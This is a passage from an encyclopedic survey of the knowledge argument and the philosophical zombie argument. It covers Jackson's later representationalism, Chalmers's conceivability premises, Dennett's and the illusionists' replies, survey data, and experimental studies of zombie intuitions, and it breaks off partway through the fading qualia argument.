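According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most physicalists accept line 3 and deny that line 4 follows from it. In their view, Mary gains new knowledge, but of a physical fact that she already knew in another way. The encyclopedia gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realizes "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, but many philosophers would say that he already knew the fact itself.

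In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers argues that Mary's ignorance is unlike John's ignorance of his own location. Ignorance of one's own location disappears from an outsider's point of view. An observer who knew every physical fact would know everything about where John was. But if that observer had never seen red either, they would still not know what Mary was about to experience. Her ignorance therefore doesn't come from failing to locate herself in the world.

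This answer works against physicalists who compare Mary's new knowledge to knowledge expressed with "I" and "here". Other physicalists appeal to phenomenal concepts, which are special ways of thinking about an experience that people have once they have had the experience. They must explain how Mary's new concept adds to her knowledge without bringing in a non-physical property by which she picks out the experience.

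Rovelli and Ismael (2025), in *A response to Mary*, offer a recent version of the physicalist reply. They argue that if physicalism is true, knowledge must be physically realized in the knower. They infer that there is a reflexive kind of knowledge, also physical, that differs from anything a person can learn from a third-person perspective. This would explain why lectures cannot put Mary's brain into the state needed to know what red looks like. Many dualists would agree that her brain must change before she can know this, but they disagree with physicalists about whether what she then knows is a physical fact.

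### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson originally used the argument to defend epiphenomenalism, but by the late 1990s he had given up the argument's conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), he explains that he changed his mind because of how Mary's knowledge is caused. Seeing red leaves a trace in memory, and this trace sustains our later knowledge of what red looks like. Someone with a false trace of the right kind would know what red looks like without ever having seen it. Jackson adopted the rough maxim that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causal origins requires. Since purely physical causes explain how Mary comes to know what red looks like, what she learns should not go beyond the physical either.

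He noted that this reasoning assumes interactionism is false. An interactionist can say that the experience itself helps cause Mary's knowledge. Epiphenomenalists have to reject the maxim, at least for knowledge of their own experiences.

The maxim gave Jackson a reason to think that the argument went wrong somewhere, but not a way to locate the error. He rejected the old-fact reply. In *Mind and Illusion* (2003), he argues that physicalists need to be able to deduce truths about experience from physical truths. He uses the temperature of a gas as his model. Scientists identify temperature with the average kinetic energy of the molecules because that energy does what temperature does. Jackson argues that unless we know a priori that temperature is whatever does those things, we might just as well conclude that gases have kinetic energy and no temperature. He adds that identities need justification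 even if they need no explanation.

Jackson traced the mistake to our picture of experience. When people describe what it is like to see a tomato, they mention redness and assume that it is a property of the experience. He came to think that it is a property the experience represents the tomato as having. Someone who believes in fairies is in a state that represents something non-physical, and physicalists can accept this as long as there are no fairies. Similarly, they can accept that experience represents things as having a special redness but deny that anything has it.

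This view, representationalism, has to explain why seeing a red ball feels different from merely believing that one is there. Jackson answers that visual experience represents a great deal at once, that its information about shape and colour cannot be separated, and that it represents immediately, without the subject having to read a sign first. It also represents objects as affecting us, and it plays a distinctive role in changing our beliefs. He claims that a state with all these features has its feel "for free". After her release, Mary is in such a state for the first time, and she can recognize, remember and imagine it. Jackson thus came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow, but said he could not see how anyone could have known they were right without representationalism.

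The philosopher Torin Alter thinks that this only moves the problem. Closer To Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* quotes his objection that a physicalist would still face "a representationalist version of the Mary challenge". Even if seeing red is just representing things in a certain way, Mary may be unable to deduce in her room what it is like to represent them that way. Chalmers's distinction between two senses of "representation" supports Alter. Jackson's list describes what a state represents, how it does so and what role it plays, and a dualist will say that physics could explain all of that without explaining how the experience feels. Jackson denies that this leaves anything unexplained, but he admits that the idea needs more elaboration and defence.

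He still held the view in 2025, when he said in Sobrado's interview *Conversation with Frank Jackson* that representationalism dissolves the explanatory gap. He now describes colours as locations in a three-dimensional similarity space of hue, saturation and brightness. Mary could work out the location of red from inside her room by a complicated calculation about how surfaces reflect light. Once outside, she simply recognizes it, much as people recognize a familiar face. Jackson added that he is not an eliminativist about what it is like to see colours. On his account, seeing something as yellow consists in representing it in a certain way and recognizing that one does. A dualist will ask whether a creature could do both without experiencing anything.

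## What a zombie is and how the argument runs

A philosophical zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious being but with no phenomenal consciousness. A zombie twin of the cook would have the same body, down to the last particle. If the twin touched the stove, its C-fibres would fire, and it would pull its hand away, swear and tell someone that it hurt. It might even join a discussion of the hard problem. But there would be nothing it is like to be the twin, and it would feel no pain. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, but philosophers disagree about whether they could have existed.

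### Behavioural, functional and physical duplicates

A behavioural duplicate of the cook would act as the cook would in any situation, regardless of what went on inside it. A functional duplicate would also share the cook's internal causal organization, perhaps in a different material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example, adapted from the philosopher Ned Block, in which tiny people disable someone's brain and take over its work, each using a phone to receive and send the signals of a single neuron.

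Many physicalists accept that duplicates like these might feel nothing. An identity theorist who thinks that pain is the firing of C-fibres will say that a head full of tiny people feels no pain because it has no C-fibres. If so, functionalism is wrong about pain, but physicalism can still be true, because the difference in experience comes with a difference in physical make-up. The cook's zombie twin, however, has every physical property that the cook has, including firing C-fibres, so no physicalist can point to a physical difference to explain why only the cook is in pain.

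The twin's behaviour must also have physical causes. If a non-physical force moved its arm, physicalists could dismiss the case, because they think physical causes are enough to move ours.

### From Stout to Chalmers

The zombie world first appeared in an objection to epiphenomenalism. In the nineteenth century, some thinkers believed both that physical causes explain all human behaviour and that consciousness is not physical. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata", whose experiences have no effect on what they do. In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout pointed out that, if Huxley was right, the physical world could have run exactly as it has without anyone ever experiencing anything. People would still have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible.

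Later philosophers used similar cases against physicalism. In *Body and Mind* (1970), Keith Campbell argued against the identity theory by describing an "imitation man" whose brain states match ours in every physical and chemical property, but who feels no pain and sees no colours. In 1974 Robert Kirk introduced the word "zombie" and used the argument against physicalism in general. He held that physicalists must think the physical truths about the world entail the mental truths by logical or conceptual necessity, so physicalism would be false if even one zombie were possible.

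Kirk later changed his mind and has argued against zombies in several books. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on zombies, he says his early arguments for their possibility fell well short because they relied on much the same intuitions as the idea itself.

Few philosophers took much notice of Kirk's argument until Chalmers developed it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *Describing zombies*, a post on a philosophy forum, summarizes the book's basic argument. Our world contains conscious experiences. There is a logically possible world that is physically identical to ours but in which the positive facts about our consciousness do not hold. So those facts are over and above the physical facts, and materialism is false. Chalmers later divided the claim about logical possibility into two parts, and most of the debate since has been about the step between them.

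### The argument with P and Q

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe and Q a truth about experience. The simple form of the argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

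The argument is valid, so a physicalist has to reject one of the first three lines. Line 1 is an epistemic claim about what reasoning can rule out. Line 2 connects that to a modal claim about how things could have been. Line 3 connects the modal claim to a metaphysical one about what our world is like. Type A physicalists reject line 1 and type B physicalists reject line 2. Chalmers considers line 3 relatively uncontroversial.

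Kind (2011), in *Chalmers' Zombie Argument*, states the argument once for individual zombies and once for a zombie world, a universe physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. The zombie-world version is safer for the dualist. Against individual zombies, a physicalist might hold that what a brain experiences depends partly on its surroundings, and so accept that a duplicate of the cook somewhere very different might not be in pain. Similarly, a perfect copy of an El Greco can differ from the original in price because the two canvases have different histories. This reply fails against the zombie-world version because P describes the surroundings too.

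### Inverts and partial zombies

If Q is the truth that someone is conscious, then a world where P is true and Q is false is a zombie world. But Q can also be the truth that the cook's hand hurts, and then the argument needs only a world where P is true and the cook's hand doesn't hurt. The cook could be a partial zombie, who sees the stove and hears the pan sizzle as we do but feels no pain. Or the cook could be an invert, who has a different experience instead of the usual one, such as a tickle instead of pain. Kripke's God would have created inverts if He had let creatures feel C-fibre stimulation as a tickle. In the best-known case, the inverted spectrum, a person sees ripe tomatoes the way others see grass but has learned to call them "red" like everyone else.

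The difference can be even smaller. Suppose that in a world physically identical to ours, one person sees a tomato as a very slightly different shade of red for one second. If that is possible, the physical facts do not determine every fact about experience, and physicalism is false.

The smaller cases help a dualist whose opponent cannot make sense of a zombie. Someone might think, for example, that a working human brain must come with some experience, but still be able to conceive of that experience being different. However, the smaller cases support a weaker conclusion. If inverts are possible, the physical facts leave open which experiences people have, but they might still guarantee that people have some. Showing that they don't guarantee any experience would require the possibility of a physically identical world without any.

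### What counts as conceivable

Line 1 is hard to judge without knowing what "conceivable" means. Some philosophers who accept that zombies are conceivable use the word very loosely. Christopher Hill, for instance, argued that no substantive a priori ties connect the concepts of pain and C-fibre stimulation, because a person can fully master either concept without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, by this standard, people could also conceive of pi being a rational number, meaning one whole number divided by another. Mathematicians have proved that pi is not rational, so some things that are conceivable in this sense are impossible.

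A looser sense of "conceivable" makes line 1 easier to accept, because more things count as conceivable, but it makes line 2 harder to accept, because more of those things will turn out to be impossible. The argument works only if both lines are true under the same sense of "conceivable".

Chalmers starts from the idea that a hypothesis is conceivable if it is coherent, so that nobody can rule it out a priori. He then distinguishes prima facie from ideal conceivability. A hypothesis is prima facie conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out by a priori reasoning on first consideration. It is ideally conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. The hypothesis that 2 + 2 = 5 is conceivable in neither sense, while a flying pig is almost certainly conceivable in both. The denial of a very complicated theorem is prima facie conceivable for most people but not ideally conceivable,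 because a perfect reasoner would find the proof.

Philosophers often use Goldbach's conjecture as a counterexample to line 2. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample cannot rule out either the conjecture or its denial, so both are prima facie conceivable. But truths about numbers could not have been otherwise, so only one is possible.

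Chalmers answers that there is no reason to think both are ideally conceivable. If the conjecture is false, he is clearly right, because a perfect reasoner could find an even number that breaks the rule by checking one number after another. If the conjecture is true, that search would never end, so his answer depends on a perfect reasoner having some other way to see that it is true.

Chalmers therefore uses ideal conceivability in both lines. This makes line 2 more plausible, but it turns line 1 into a claim about what a reasoner better than any human could conceive. When Chalmers wrote in 1996 that he could "discern no contradiction" in the description of a zombie, he was reporting what he could see on reflection, and he accepted that such an intuition could be wrong. Type C physicalists think the intuition is wrong and zombies are only prima facie conceivable.

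The other distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A person conceives of something negatively if they consider it and cannot rule it out, and positively if they imagine a coherent situation in which it is true. For example, someone can conceive negatively that Goldbach's conjecture is false without any idea of which even number would violate it.

To positively conceive of a zombie, a person needs more than a mental picture, because a picture of the twin at the stove would look exactly like a picture of the cook. The person must also interpret the imagined situation as one in which the twin feels nothing. The conception is ideal only if no amount of added detail about neurons and molecules reveals a contradiction, and perfect reflection still shows that the situation contains no experience. Chalmers thinks Descartes had something like positive conceivability in mind when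 he relied on what he could conceive clearly and distinctly.

Anything that is ideally positively conceivable is also ideally negatively conceivable, because nobody could coherently imagine a situation that a priori reasoning rules out. The reverse is less obvious, because there might be hypotheses that no reasoning can rule out but that nobody can coherently imagine being true. Chalmers argues elsewhere that there are no such hypotheses, and for most purposes he accepts either form of the argument. A cautious dualist can use the positive form, which makes line 1 a stronger claim and line 2 a weaker one.

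These distinctions do not help with Kripke's example of heat. Even a perfect reasoner could not rule out a priori that heat is something other than molecular motion, yet according to Kripke, heat could not have been anything else. To defend line 2 against such cases, Chalmers needs a further distinction, which he takes from two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning.

### Ghosts, blockers and the third premise

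Line 3 relies on the widely accepted claim that physicalism requires the physical facts to necessitate the facts about experience. If P could have been true while the cook felt nothing, the physical facts do not necessitate the cook's pain. But the requirement is hard to state exactly.

In *Blocking Definitions of Materialism*, Hawthorne points out that a physicalist should accept that ghosts are possible. Some possible world might then contain everything physical in ours, plus some immaterial beings with minds. That world would be physically identical to ours but mentally different. This possibility doesn't threaten physicalism, which is a claim only about what our world contains. So it is slightly too strong to say that if physicalism is true, any world physically identical to ours is identical in every other respect.

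The zombie argument needs a matching correction, because line 3 fails when Q is the truth that no ghost is in pain. If ghosts are possible, P could have been true while Q was false, but physicalism about our world could still be correct.

Chalmers gives two ways to repair it. The first is to require Q to be a positive truth, meaning one that holds in every world containing a duplicate of ours. "The cook's hand hurts" is a positive truth, because adding ghosts to the world would not take the pain away. The second is to add a "that's all" clause to P, an idea he credits to Jackson. Under this clause, the world is a minimal one in which P is true, containing nothing beyond what P requires. If physicalism is correct, any world that fits both P and the clause must match ours in every truth about experience, including negative ones.

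Blockers raise a further difficulty. Suppose that in some possible world a blocker, such as an immaterial spirit, stops the cook's brain from giving rise to pain without changing anything physical. The cook would then be a partial zombie, and if enough blockers did this to everyone, there would be a zombie world. Stephan Leuenberger (2008) suggested that physicalists could accept that such worlds are possible, because consciousness in our world, which contains no blockers, would still depend only on physical facts.

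The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is inconsistent with the view that conscious states are identical to, or constituted by, physical or functional states. A spirit might stop a stove from warming the room, but if heat is molecular motion, it could not remove the heat and leave the motion unchanged. Likewise, if pain is a brain state, a spirit could not remove the pain and leave the brain state unchanged. Only a physicalist who thinks that the brain gives rise to pain in some way weaker than identity or constitution can therefore appeal to blockers, and it is doubtful whether that view still counts as physicalism.

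The "that's all" clause also lets dualists avoid the problem of blockers. A world with a blocking spirit contains something that P does not require, so the clause excludes it. Dualists can instead ask about a world with our physics but no spirits and no experience. To resist the argument, physicalists would have to show that zombies are conceivable only when something blocks their consciousness, but the usual description of a zombie includes no blocker.

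The clause works less well for inverts. P may not require an invert's tickle, and if it does not, the invert's world does not satisfy the clause either. A dualist who relies on inverts has to restrict Q to positive truths and find another answer to blockers.

Some Russellian monists can question line 3 on other grounds, because they count the intrinsic nature of matter as physical, along with the structure that physics describes. On their view, a zombie that shared only the structure of the cook's body would not be a complete physical duplicate, so its possibility would not refute physicalism in this broader sense.

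### How philosophers divide

In 2020 PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take its survey. Most were at departments in English-speaking countries, and the rest were elsewhere but published in English. According to *Survey Results*, 1,785 (23%) took part. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer on zombies. It also gives results from a smaller group of departments, which can be compared with those from 2009.

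| Zombies are | 2020, all respondents | 2009, selected departments | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Conceivable but not possible | 36.5% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |
| Other | 22.5% | 25.1% | 30.1% |

The figures for all respondents leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the topic well enough. The other two columns include them under "other", so only those two columns can be compared. Between 2009 and 2020, support for the possibility of zombies fell by about three percentage points in these departments, support for their inconceivability fell by almost as much, and "other" rose by five points.

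About 61% of all respondents thought zombies at least conceivable. The largest group thought them conceivable but not possible, as type B physicalists do. However, the answers did not distinguish prima facie from ideal conceivability, so some in this group may think that a perfect reasoner would rule zombies out.

Physicalism about the mind was favoured by 51.9% of respondents and non-physicalism by 32.1%, while 15.9% gave another answer. Non-physicalism had 556 supporters, but only 393 respondents said zombies are possible, so many philosophers must reject physicalism without relying on the possibility of zombies. About 1,000 respondents also answered a more specific question about consciousness. Functionalism received 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, the identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature) 7.5%, and eliminativism, which denies that consciousness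 exists, 4.5%. A similar number answered a question about the hard problem, and 62.4% said there is one.

In a more recent survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), laypeople answered the same questions about consciousness and about digestion. One question was whether a physical basis is sufficient for each, which is close to asking whether zombies are impossible. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed.

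## The functionalist reply that zombies cannot be conceived

Philosophers who call zombies inconceivable reject the first premise of the zombie argument, usually because they are functionalists. If pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, then the zombie twin of a person in pain is also in pain, because something in its brain plays that role. A twin with that state but no pain would be a contradiction, like a brother who is not a sibling.

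### The case for the first premise

Dualists start from the fact that nobody can point to a contradiction in the description of a zombie. A complete account of how the particles in the twin's body behave includes nothing about experience, so adding "and it feels nothing" doesn't seem to contradict it. In 1996 Chalmers supported this intuition with five arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Two of them don't depend on the Mary or inverted-colour thought experiments.

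One argument that zombies are conceivable uses Ned Block's example of tiny people who take over the work of a person's neurons. Block also imagined the population of China organized to do what a brain does. He thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind, and used the case to argue against functionalism. Some functionalists reply that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers can leave that open, because he needs only the weaker claim that one can coherently suppose it is not conscious. A zombie differs from Block's system only in having neurons where the system has people. If there is no contradiction in supposing that the system lacks experience, it is hard to see why replacing the people with neurons would create one.

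Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, distrusts Block's intuition about what would actually happen. He points out that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and yet they do. This weakens Block's case against functionalism but supports the first premise, since it suggests that nothing we know about neurons makes it obvious that they produce experience. A committed functionalist will still reject an argument that starts from a system that does everything a brain does and feels nothing. Brian Loar also doubted that we can conceive of such a system.

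The other argument is what Chalmers calls the absence of analysis. Someone who says that P entails the cook's pain should be able to give some idea of how. With genes this is easy, because the physical facts about DNA show that it passes on hereditary traits. For pain, the only available analyses describe what pain does, and Chalmers thinks these leave out how it feels. If he is right, nothing in the concept of pain makes it contradictory to suppose that P holds and the cook feels no pain. On this argument, the functionalist has to show that an analysis of pain in terms of causal roles is correct.

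### Functionalism about the concept and about the property

Analytic functionalists, such as David Armstrong, hold that our concept of pain is the concept of a state with a certain causal role, so anyone who thinks the matter through will see that a functional duplicate of a person in pain must be in pain.

Other functionalists make the empirical claim that pain turns out to be a functional state, much as water turned out to be H2O, and say that nobody could have learned this by analysing the concept. On this view, zombies are conceivable but impossible. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers classes this as type B physicalism. Only analytic functionalism, or something close to it, threatens the first premise.

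Eliminativists, who say that consciousness does not exist, are closer to analytic functionalists than they seem. Both hold that the cook detects the damage, reports it and tries to stop it, and that there is no further fact about how it feels. As Chalmers observes, they disagree mainly about whether to use the word "conscious" for these capacities or for the further fact.

A functionalist cannot assume the functional analysis of consciousness when arguing against zombies, because the dualist argues that this analysis leaves something out. But any independent argument for analytic functionalism would count against zombies. Chalmers has looked for such arguments and finds that most presuppose their conclusion. Georges Rey, for example, argued that there is no reason to believe in qualia because we do not need them to explain behaviour, but this argument works only if behaviour is all there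 is to explain.

Thomas Nagel raised a difficulty for Armstrong in 1970. People sometimes wonder whether others have experiences like their own, or any at all. If analytic functionalism is right, to wonder whether the cook feels pain is just to wonder whether the cook is in a state with a certain role, a question that hardly troubles anyone. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, extends the point to the hard problem, which should bother us no more than the easy ones if analytic functionalism is right. A functionalist can answer that correct analyses are not always obvious, and that people may be puzzled by a question without noticing that it is the same as one they find easy. But the functionalist then has to explain why so many people fail to notice this, even after long reflection. Daniel Dennett's explanation is that they do not imagine zombies properly.

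### Dennett's charge

Allin Cottrell remarks that a persuasive case against the conceivability of zombies would also undercut the explanatory gap, and so clear the way for functional accounts of consciousness such as Dennett's.

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), Dennett argues that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task" and imagine something that violates their own definition. One of his examples is Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger's claim that a population of zombies would be extremely unlikely to develop words for mental states. But zombies by definition behave exactly as we do, so they would be just as likely to develop such words as we were.

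Dennett calls a zombie that can monitor its own internal states a zimbo. The cook's twin must be a zimbo, because it can answer questions about what the burn was like, and then about what it was like to answer them. It also has states that work just as the cook's beliefs do, including a belief that it is conscious and a belief that its hand hurts. A zimbo that touched a hot stove would be as upset as we are by remembering the pain or expecting more of it, and just as unwilling to touch the stove again. When Dennett tested his students on this, they mistakenly reasoned that zombies would pull their hands away but would not be upset by the memory or the expectation. That might be true of a very simple creature.

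Flanagan and Polger asked why pain should hurt so much if a damage alarm would do the same job. Dennett answers that in simple animals the alarm may lead straight to withdrawal, but in people other drives can override it. The resulting struggle produces complaints, resolutions to be more careful, thoughts about how awful the pain is, and lasting memories. In his view the hurting consists of all these effects together, so explaining them explains why pain hurts. Since the twin has all of them too, Dennett thinks the contrast between the twin and the cook is an illusion.

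Dennett compares consciousness to health. Suppose someone claimed to imagine a body whose organs all worked perfectly but which was not healthy, and then asked what health was for. They would be treating health as a separate component that could be missing. He thinks people who subtract consciousness from a working brain make the same mistake. He challenges his opponents to name a difference between conscious beings and zombies that does not also separate zimbos, which are zombies that monitor their own internal states, from simpler zombies.

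Dennett is right about Flanagan and Polger, and his test is a good one. But a dualist can pass it by granting the twin everything a zimbo has, including the complaints and the sleepless night, while still denying it any experience. This description violates no definition, so Dennett can no longer accuse the dualist of careless imagination. He says he cannot prove a priori that belief in zombies would vanish if philosophers imagined them correctly. To find a contradiction in the description, he would need to show that consciousness, like health, is nothing more than the proper working of the parts.

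### The comparison with life

Dennett's best-known argument that zombies cannot be conceived is an analogy with vitalism, the view that living things contain something beyond physical mechanisms. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life. The vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things but is not alive. Dennett would reply that nobody can imagine that, and he thinks Chalmers deserves the same answer.

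Chalmers replies that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary for a reason. Real vitalists doubted that a physical system could perform the complex functions of living things. They did not ask why life accompanied those functions, so once biologists had explained the functions, no reason for vitalism remained. Broad's view of life fits this description.

Paul Churchland similarly imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher insisting that electromagnetic theory could never explain "luminescence". Chalmers points out that this philosopher's arguments, including one about a blind Mary and another about a universe with the same electromagnetic waves in which everything is dark, all rely on what it is like to see light. If we set experience aside, there is no reason to think physics leaves out anything about light. More generally, we observe only the structure of external objects and what they do. Chalmers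 thinks experience is the one case in which we have access to something else.

Dennett says he finds only functions and dispositions when he examines his own mind. His examples include his delight in some things and dismay at others, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind at once, and his being moved to tears by remembering the death of someone he loved. Without these functions and dispositions, he says, nothing would remain except some people's odd conviction that there is a leftover "qualitative content" with no power to move or annoy us.

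Chalmers finds the list incomplete because, when he introspects, the visual field itself and the feeling of an emotion strike him most. He also borrows a reply from Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If we could subtract the hue from a colour, perhaps nothing visible would remain, but this would not show that a colour is only a hue. Similarly, even if no experience could exist without its functions, an experience might be more than those functions.

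Dennett also wants independent evidence before anyone counts experience as a fundamental property like mass and charge. Otherwise, he says, we might as well count cuteness as one too. Chalmers answers that physicists postulate such properties to explain other things, whereas experience is one of the things we are trying to explain.

The history of biology therefore gives less support to functionalism than Dennett suggests, since no large group of people made the mistake he describes. But even an imaginary vitalist shows that a person can feel sure that something remains to be explained and be wrong. Chalmers needs a reason to trust his conviction about experience more than the vitalist's about life. If scientists could explain his conviction without mentioning experience, that would cast doubt on his reason.

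### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Illusionists think scientists will be able to do this. They hold that phenomenal consciousness, as dualists describe it, only seems to exist. Weak illusionists accept that people are phenomenally conscious but say we are wrong about some features of this consciousness, such as whether it is non-physical. Strong illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists at all. Frankish (2022), in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, takes the strong view and accepts that there is a sense in which we are all zombies. He denies that this means, as some critics conclude, that nobody has feelings or can suffer. For him, the cook's pain is real, but it has no special inner quality beyond its functional role.

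A strong illusionist can oppose the zombie argument without finding a contradiction in P without Q. If Q is the claim that the cook has an experience with this special quality, the illusionist thinks that P is true and Q is false in our own world, so the conceivability of P without Q does not count against physicalism. Frankish adds that even if everyone conceived of consciousness as a non-physical glow, this would not show that we have one. Dualists would also have to show that the conception is accurate, perhaps by arguing that introspection reveals the nature of experience.

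Illusionists still have to explain why people believe in the glow. Chalmers calls a more neutral version of this task the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so finding the mechanism behind it is one of the easy problems. The explanation must be topic-neutral, meaning that it does not mention experience. For example, the brain might keep a model of its own perception and attention that leaves out the underlying machinery and represents these processes as simple, special qualities. Anyone with such a model would find the qualities hard to reconcile with neurons. The cook's twin would have the same model and be just as puzzled.

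Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, wants scientists to ask what happens after some content reaches consciousness, and expects the answers to dissolve the hard problem. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he takes the view seriously and says he would hold it if he were a materialist. He formulates the argument for it roughly as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
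2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Similar arguments target belief in God. If evolution and upbringing would have led people to believe in God whether or not God exists, the belief could be true only by luck.

In one of his three replies, Chalmers argues that when someone in pain thinks "I am feeling this", the pain is part of the belief. The cook's zombie twin, who has no pain, would say the same words without having the same belief. Explaining the cook's words would therefore not fully explain the cook's belief.

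He also rejects the assumption that only a suitable cause can justify a belief. In his view, the cook is directly acquainted with the pain, and that acquaintance justifies the belief whatever caused it. An explanation of what people say might remove an outside observer's reason for believing in experience, but not the reason each of us has in our own case.

Finally, an explanation can leave out consciousness even if what it explains depends on consciousness. A programmer can explain what a computer does without mentioning silicon, although silicon carries out the computation. Consciousness might likewise carry out the processes that a topic-neutral explanation describes. This reply is available to interactionists and some Russellian monists, but not to epiphenomenalists, who think experience has no physical effects.

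An illusionist will find the first two replies unconvincing, since both assume that the cook has an experience to be acquainted with. The twin would also give these replies, with equal confidence. But the debunking argument shows at most that a belief lacks justification, while illusionists claim that the belief is false. No one yet has a complete topic-neutral explanation, either. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that finding one will help, because each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain in its own way why people report a problem, and we cannot tell which explanation is correct. White may be too pessimistic about the details, since a good explanation might show that a particular intuition comes from a bias, and a dualist would then have to stop relying on it.

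### Experiments on zombie intuitions

The word "zombie" may bias people's intuitions. In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Fischer and Sytsma tested whether people imagine philosophical zombies as unconscious partly because film zombies are. They recruited native English speakers raised in North America with little or no training in philosophy. Of 638 people who qualified, 247 passed an attention check and comprehension questions about the story.

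All participants read a story in which future scientists scan an average person and build an exact physical copy, "molecule by molecule", which behaves just like the original but in which "all is dark inside". The story called the copy a "zombie" for about half the participants and a "duplicate" for the others. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate statements about what the copy would be like. On average, those who read about a duplicate agreed that it would be conscious, while those who read about a zombie were neutral.

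Fischer and Sytsma then looked at the 188 participants who clearly accepted that the copy had the same kind of brain as the original and behaved the same way. The table shows the percentage of them who nevertheless disagreed with each statement about consciousness.

| Statement | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
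| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, and many participants seem not to have understood the statement. In the other rows, the word "zombie" made people 1.6 to 2 times as likely to deny consciousness. It also made them more willing to accept typical film-zombie traits, even some that the story excluded. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most laypeople cannot conceive of them. More religious participants were slightly less likely to call the copy conscious, while education made no notable difference.

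Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, objects that the study asks the wrong questions. "Zombie" means a duplicate without consciousness, so of course people say a zombie lacks consciousness. If asked whether a duplicate of himself would be conscious, he would say yes, because the laws of nature in our world would make it so. Neither answer shows whether a non-conscious duplicate is conceivable. He adds that earlier philosophers made the same argument with labels such as "imitation man", and that it was apparently no less effective.

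As a physicalist, Frankish welcomes the result, but he sees a similar problem. To imagine a philosophical zombie, a person has to imagine a bare duplicate, which has the original's physical properties and no others. Participants may have taken "duplicate" to mean a rich one, which also has whatever the laws of nature normally add. Those who did would call it conscious even if they were dualists.

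The phrase "all is dark inside" should have prevented this, but Fischer and Sytsma found that people can also take the metaphor to mean full of bad thoughts and feelings. Asking people directly whether the case was conceivable worked no better. In a pilot study, those who said it was were no less likely than others to call it contradictory, which suggests that they were not using "conceivable" in the philosophers' sense.

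The studies more seriously threaten the claim that nearly everyone feels the hard problem. Chalmers wrote in 1997 that most people find it obvious that there is more to explain than functions, and he cited informal surveys. Fischer and Sytsma report contrary figures. When Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked people whether science could one day fully explain having headaches, only 7% disagreed. In three studies by Diaz, 20 to 25% rejected claims such as that the feeling of pain is just neural activity. Gottlieb and Lombrozo did find that the more people thought a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less they expected science to explain it. But *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* reports that participants on average still expected an explanation for nearly every phenomenon. Dualists can reply that polls cannot settle the first premise, because it concerns what perfect reasoning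 could rule out. That reply does not help their claim that functionalists deny what everyone can see, which the figures weaken.

### Fading qualia

Functionalists sometimes argue that a perfect functional copy of a person would surely be conscious, whatever it was made of. A property dualist can agree, and Chalmers has defended the claim as a law of nature.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system has experiences, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has experiences of exactly the same kind. A description of a functional organization lists the system's components and their possible states, and specifies how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on the present states of all the components and on the inputs. What the components are made of does not matter. The description must be fine enough to settle how the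 system would behave in any situation, and for a brain the level of single neurons is probably enough.

Suppose the principle is false, and that a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons could share a person's organization and feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn the person into a copy of the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip. Each chip would respond to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour would never change. Since the person is conscious at the start and the final system is not, experience must disappear either suddenly or gradually.

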